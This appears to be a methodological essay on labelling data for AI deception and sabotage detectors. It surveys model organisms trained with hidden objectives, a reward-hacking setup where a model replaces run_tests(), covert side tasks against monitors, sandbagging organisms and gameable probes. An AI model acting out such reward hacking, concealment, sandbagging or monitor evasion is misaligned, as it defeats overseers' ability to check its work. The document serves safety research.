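| Reviewers in a hurry (weak supervisor) | None to choose | 0 | 0.67 |
| Prompt with randomly labelled examples | First wording written, four examples | 0 | 0.68 |
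| Trusted judge alone | First wording written | None known | 0.70 |
| **Probe, no-oracle version** | Layer with the lowest loss, sign that agrees with the hurried reviewers | 0 | 0.73 |
| **Probe, few-label version** | Layer, sign and prompt chosen with labels | 200 | 0.80 |
| Simple classifier | Defaults fixed in advance, trained on the same labels | 200 | 0.81 |
| Ceiling | Probe trained and tuned with labels | 4,200 | 0.88 |

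*The no-oracle probe's score is the average over 20 random starting points, which ranged from 0.58 to 0.79. The judge is a chat model, so nobody outside the company that trained it can be sure its training included no labelled sabotage.*

Tuning with labels accounts for 7 of the 14 points in the announced gain, since the probe's score falls from 0.80 to 0.73 without it. Another 4 points came from comparing the probe with a zero-shot prompt, which scores 0.66, instead of the trusted judge alone, which scores 0.70. The remaining 3 points could be noise, because the margin of error for the difference between two detectors on a test of this size is about 4.5 points if their scores are unrelated, or about 3 if they are moderately correlated.

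The share of the gap to the ceiling that the probe closes falls even more. The probe closes 14 of the 22 points between the zero-shot prompt and the ceiling (64%) in the announcement's figures, but 3 of 18 points (17%) in the no-oracle comparison.

With 200 labels the probe is a decent detector, but a simple classifier trained on the same labels does just as well. The team might still prefer the probe if it takes less compute to run or works better on other kinds of sabotage, though it would need evidence for either. It should also publish the settings it considered, the rule it used to choose among them and the number of times it opened the sealed test. If the team changes the probe because of these results, the 1,000 test labels become tuning labels, so the next version will have used 1,200 labels and will need a new sealed test.

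## Evidence that does not rest on judging the behaviour

The team in that example can label its 500 sabotaged transcripts because it planted the sabotage, so nobody has to recognise it by reading. Several other sources of labels similarly rely on a record of what caused the behaviour or what happened afterwards. Each still depends on human or AI judgement at some point, and an auditor has to find out where.

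### A planted objective

A model organism is a model that researchers train to show a known unwanted behaviour, so that others can try to detect it. In 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained one at Anthropic and described it in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They wanted it to do whatever it believed reward models score highly, even when it knew users wouldn't like it.

Researchers invented 52 biases, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, and trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on AI-written documents that presented these biases as real. They then trained the model to exploit 47 of the biases and held back the other five. One of the 47 was a supposed penalty for admitting that flaws in training might affect a model's behaviour, so the model learned to hide its objective.

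This training could have produced 47 separate habits instead of one objective. The researchers checked the five biases they had held back, and the model exploited those more often too. It also exploited new biases that it had only read about in a news article in the prompt, and did so more when the article was about reward models than when it was about, for example, mathematicians. This is good evidence of a general objective. Another Claude model judged whether each reply exploited a bias, but this is easy to judge in cases such as whether a recipe contains chocolate.

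Four teams who knew nothing about the training then investigated the model. They had to explain the model's odd habit of ending poems with a verse about the poem itself, and list other behaviours with the same cause. To pass, a report had to trace the habit to the invented biases and identify more than 90% of them.

| Team | Access | Found the objective? | Researcher-hours until the key discovery |
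|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model weights and training data | Yes | 1.5 |
| 2 | Model weights and training data | Yes | 31 |
| 3 | The same, but no sparse autoencoders | Yes | 10 |
| 4 | Could only send prompts to the model | No | More than 70, without success |

*Sparse autoencoders break a model's activations into features that people can interpret.*

Because the organisers had a written list of the biases, they could grade the reports without deciding whether the model was misaligned. But all three successful teams made their key discovery by finding the planted documents, which made up one in 10,000 of the pretraining samples they received. Marks and colleagues later ran an ordinary text search of that data, using the sentence Team 1 had used to probe the model's activations. The 20th closest match was a planted document, although the search did not use the model. A real hidden objective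 probably wouldn't come with documents describing it, so the exercise supports a fairly narrow claim about what auditors can find with this kind of access.

### What a known cause leaves open

Smith and colleagues had hoped that model organisms would get around the difficulty of labelling deception, but concluded that model organisms mostly don't. Fine-tuning shapes what a model does, so a model trained to lie may have learned only a reflex. Researchers can try to plant a belief by training on documents that assume it is true, but they then have to check that the model holds it, using the same methods they would use on any other model. If they also train the model to hide the belief, they can no longer check by asking. Researchers who know where the behaviour came from still don't know whether it resembles the behaviour they fear.

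*Did you lie?* surveys seven families of released model organisms and finds limited evidence that they held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. It then introduces 13 new ones with more careful checks. One has a planted belief that its user is a woman. Asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French for the user, it writes "je suis allée", the feminine form, but it denies knowing the user's gender when asked. The translation is evidence of the belief, and using it doesn't require catching the lie. FAR.AI gives another kind of evidence in *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026). Its organism works the word "incidentally" into answers about physics and denies having any such goal, but admits it when the prompt contains a password.

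How a behaviour is planted also affects how easy it is to find. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours and had an AI agent investigate them. The best tool, which generates many text openings for the model to complete, raised the agent's success rate from 35.5% to 58.0%. Most of the gain came from models trained on documents describing the behaviour, and much less came from models trained on example conversations.

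In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training methods to plant the same harmless quirks, such as a fixation on submarines, and adjusted the training so that each quirk appeared about equally often whichever method was used. Tools for reading activations still varied widely in how well they recovered the quirk. They often did worse when the researchers had mixed the quirk into the model's ordinary training instead of adding it afterwards. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), a study of 33 model organisms, suggests a reason. A detector might be picking up the traces of narrow training, which a naturally deceptive model wouldn't have.

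Organisms can also make a tool look worse than it is. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) argue in *How to train your model organism* that training often damages the model. They compare two organisms that both show the planted behaviour 71% of the time, but one keeps repeating itself in ordinary chat. Across 19 organisms, a tool that translates activations into words worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge (correlation 0.76). A detector's score on a single organism, whether high or low, is therefore hard to interpret. Reporting the range of scores across organisms made in several ways would be more informative.

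### Outcomes that a program can check

Running code can sometimes supply the label. In a 2025 environment for studying reward hacking, the small model Qwen3-4B learns to solve programming problems. The prompt mentions that a function, run_tests(), will check each solution. A deliberate loophole, which the model isn't told about, lets it replace that function with its own. The researchers also run a full set of hidden tests, and they count a solution as a reward hack if it fails those tests but passes the model's own version of run_tests().

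Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack 0.09% of the time. After training, 79% of its solutions were reward hacks, and in another 14% it solved the problem correctly but replaced the function anyway. The researchers provided an opportunity and a reward but no examples of cheating, so this setup is closer to how the behaviour might arise by accident.

The hidden tests also showed that an AI judge was a weak detector of reward hacks. It was right 67% of the time on responses set aside for testing, but only about 50% while the model was training. A team that relied on the judge for its labels would have had no way to notice this weakness.

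Deciding what counts as cheating still requires judgement. On the set-aside responses, the same judge scored 84% when the target included correct solutions that replaced the function. The tests can also be wrong, as the debate experiments on BigCodeBench showed. Even perfect tests show only that the code fails and that the model replaced the check, not whether the model meant to deceive anyone. A sabotage detector needs more evidence than a failed test, because unintentional bugs also cause failures.

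### Games and secret tasks

In February 2026, FAR.AI invited about 25 researchers to discuss how to detect deception (*What We Learned at the FAR.AI Deception Workshop*, 2026). One group proposed around 30 ways to evaluate lie detectors and voted on them. The favourite was a contest in which one team trains a model to carry out a secret task without setting off another team's monitor. Social deception games also did well because it is clear who is deceiving. The group gave low ratings to transcripts of models following an instruction to lie because it considered them too easy or too unrealistic.

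*Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses a text version of one such game, Among Us. Most players are crewmates, who complete tasks, and a few are impostors, who try to eliminate the crewmates. Everyone then meets to vote on whom to eject. Each player's role is recorded, so researchers know who has a reason to deceive.

However, the role doesn't determine whether a particular sentence is a lie. An impostor who claims to have been in the kitchen may be telling the truth. Researchers can check that claim against the game's record of movements, but someone has to judge whether "I don't trust Red" is sincere. A detector might also score well just by recognising the role, especially if it reads the activations of a model whose prompt includes "you are the impostor". A fairer test would check whether the detector can tell impostors' lies from their true statements.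 The game's rules also allow lying, so the doubts about role-play remain.

Secret tasks have a similar gap between the instruction and the act. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) describes the study behind the FIBS dataset, in which coding agents were given an ordinary task and some were also told to complete a hidden side task. The instruction identifies the episodes with a side task but not the step at which the agent starts on it, so an AI judge, Claude Haiku 5.5, labelled the steps. Steps before the agent started on the side task counted as honest, which partly prevents a probe from scoring well just by detecting the instruction.

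On one set of scenarios, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, only slightly above the strongest AI monitor's 0.977. Several commercial models did worse as monitors because their providers blocked many of the requests. The researchers ran the probes after asking the agent a follow-up question. On a second set with longer episodes, vaguer questions caused false alarms, so they asked, "Did you take actions towards a hidden side task?" That wording describes exactly what they had planted, and a team watching for an unknown kind of sabotage couldn't be so specific.

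### Experts who check non-experts

Sandwiching tests oversight techniques on tasks that experts can judge and non-experts can't. As *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) describes it, a non-expert uses an oversight technique to supervise a model capable of the task. Researchers then compare the outcome with what the model achieves under expert supervision.

Suppose people without medical training answer 55% of a set of medical questions correctly on their own and 70% with a model's help, while doctors answer 90%. The model's help has closed 15 points of the 35-point gap between non-experts and experts, or 43%. But if the model answers 75% correctly by itself, the non-experts would have scored higher by accepting all of its answers.

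*Confirmation bias* (2025) compared several forms of assistance with a strong baseline in which people could question the model however they liked. In two studies, none of the assisted groups did better overall than the baseline. Poor guidance may be part of the reason, since experts found much of the AI-written research guidance in the second study unhelpful.

Sandwiching still relies on judgement, but the judgement comes from experts who are better at it than the people being tested and are kept apart from them. It can show that a technique helps people assess work beyond their own ability, provided that the experts don't rely on the same AI-written summaries as the people being tested. Applying the result to work that no expert can assess is an extrapolation.

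### Written reasoning and unplanted cases

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Smith and colleagues accept that the label is generally unambiguous when this chain of thought contains a plan to deceive. But this method labels deception as honest when the model writes no plan. A detector that only spots talk of deception will therefore score as well as one that detects deception itself. More capable models may also have less need to write their plans down.

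*Did you lie?* had this problem with its own organisms, whose beliefs it had verified by reading their reasoning. An AI judge that also read the reasoning had a balanced accuracy of 0.82. The detectors that used activations or answer probabilities scored 0.50 to 0.65, although they had scored 0.81 to 0.85 when the original models lied on instruction. The paper acknowledges that its verification favoured the judge, since any organism whose belief didn't appear in its reasoning would have failed the check. Hiding the reasoning from a detector stops it from reading the label directly, but the test set still lacks the cases where the belief didn't appear in the reasoning.

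Researchers can also study falsehoods that no experimenter planted. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) asked Chinese models 90 questions about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests. The models often made false statements but sometimes answered correctly, which suggests that they had learned the facts. When asked to classify their own answers as true or false, they did nearly as well as an uncensored model.

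GPT-4.1-mini, an uncensored model, supplied the reference facts, and a second AI model checked them. Researchers also have to assume that a model that sometimes answers correctly still knows the truth in conversations where it does not answer correctly. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested their probes on the same questions, and all four types had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on every model but the smallest. However, they kept only replies that an AI judge scored above 90 or below 10 out of 100 for deception. Dropping the replies in between makes the task easier, as does dropping the disputed transcripts in the audit.

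Smith and colleagues see a clear benefit in studying agents in realistic settings, because an agent's actions can contradict what it says. But such settings also allow more innocent explanations of the agent's behaviour, and current models may not deceive strategically in them. Censorship could also be a trained reflex, but it is still worth detecting, whatever is happening inside the model.

### Hoping that simple cases generalise

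A detector trained on simple lies may also work on strategic deception, and Smith and colleagues don't claim that it will fail. They object that nobody can test it without confirmed examples of strategic deception, and developers would want such a test before delaying a release because of a detector's warning.

*Telling FIBS* is the best recent evidence for optimism. Its probes learned mainly from statements that contradict something earlier in the same transcript, which are easy to label. They then detected lies that the text doesn't give away. In one test, two organisms denied having the same hidden goal, but only one of them had it. A probe told the denials apart with an AUROC of 0.995, which no judge could do from the text alone. However, a much simpler method did about as well across all eight organisms, with a median AUROC of 0.913 against 0.908 for the probe. It compares the probabilities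 the model gives to admitting and denying a lie when asked.

The probe's AUROC was only 0.63 on one organism, which had learned to underperform at maths. After further tests, Hollinsworth and colleagues concluded that the model probably didn't believe it had this goal in that context. When they put an example of the behaviour in the prompt, the AUROC rose to 0.93. They also used activation oracles, which are models trained to describe another model's activations.

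They may well be right, but this kind of argument can become circular. If a team trusts the planted label whenever the probe agrees with it and doubts the label whenever the probe disagrees, no result can count against the probe. An activation oracle is only a partly independent check because it reads the same model's activations. It would be more convincing if, before running the probe, the team tested for the belief in some other way, as with the French translation, and excluded the organisms that failed.

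### Combining sources that fail for different reasons

| Source | Known without judging the behaviour | Where judgement returns | What a good score can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted behaviour | What the researchers trained | Whether the model learned what they intended | The detector finds behaviour planted in this way |
| Hidden tests | Whether the code passes | Choice of tests and definition of cheating | The detector finds this kind of cheating |
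| Games and secret tasks | The role or instruction | Which statements or steps are deceptive | The detector finds deception that an assigned role calls for |
| Sandwiching | Who had expert knowledge | The experts' verdicts | The technique helps non-experts where experts can check |
| Written reasoning | What the model wrote before answering | Reading a plan as deceptive, and treating silence as honesty | The detector finds deception that the model puts into words |
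| Unplanted cases | That no experimenter trained the behaviour | The true facts and whether the model knew them | The detector finds these falsehoods in these models |

In the audit's terms, most of these are stand-in tasks. They can help grade an extension or no-oracle claim, but none can establish it alone. Several together make a stronger case if they would go wrong for different reasons. Different labels don't guarantee this, because two tests can share an AI judge, a base model or a set of scenarios.

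An auditor can check each pair of tests for a single flaw that would raise both scores. In *Telling FIBS*, Claude models helped to label the secret tasks, the hidden-goal denials and the censored answers, so a mistake common to Claude models could affect all three. Another of its tests is less exposed to such mistakes. The researchers kept multiple-choice questions that a model had answered the same way ten times out of ten, then offered a hint that led it to switch, which they could confirm by comparing answer letters. The best probes also did well on this test, at least on the larger models, so shared labelling errors are unlikely to explain all of the results.

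Agreement between tests can mislead, as a constructed example shows. A team tests a probe meant to detect sabotage by coding agents. In the first test, the team trains a model to add a hidden backdoor to programs. In the second, it gives an ordinary model a secret instruction to copy passwords to another file. The labels come from the training in the first test and from the prompt in the second, and the results agree closely.

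| Test | Sabotaged runs flagged | Honest runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Planted backdoor | 90 of 100 | 5 of 100 |
| Secret instruction | 88 of 100 | 6 of 100 |
| Weakened login function | 9 of 100 | 6 of 100 |

In both tests, though, every saboteur does some work that the user didn't request, and no honest agent does. A probe that detected only unrequested work would get the same scores. For the third test, security engineers design sabotage that involves no unrequested work. The user asks for a login function, and the agent writes one that accepts some wrong passwords. A program tries those passwords to confirm that each sabotaged function accepts them and each honest one rejects them. The probe flags the sabotaged functions hardly more often than the honest ones.

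Suppose the team initially thought the probe was equally likely to be detecting sabotage or unrequested work. Both explanations predict that it will flag about 90% of the saboteurs in the first two tests, so those results leave the odds even, no matter how many runs the team adds. On the weakened functions, a sabotage detector should still flag about 90% of cases, while a detector of unrequested work should flag about 6%. A single unflagged case shifts the odds towards unrequested work by a factor of about 0.94/0.10, or 9.4. Two unflagged cases shift them by a factor of about 88 if the cases are independent.

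The probe may still detect sabotage, and weakened functions may just be unusually hard to spot. To check, the team collects 100 honest runs in which the agent also fixed a typo in a file nobody had mentioned. The probe flags 84 of them. The team could offer the probe as a detector of unrequested work, which some users would want, but it has to drop the claim that the probe detects sabotage.
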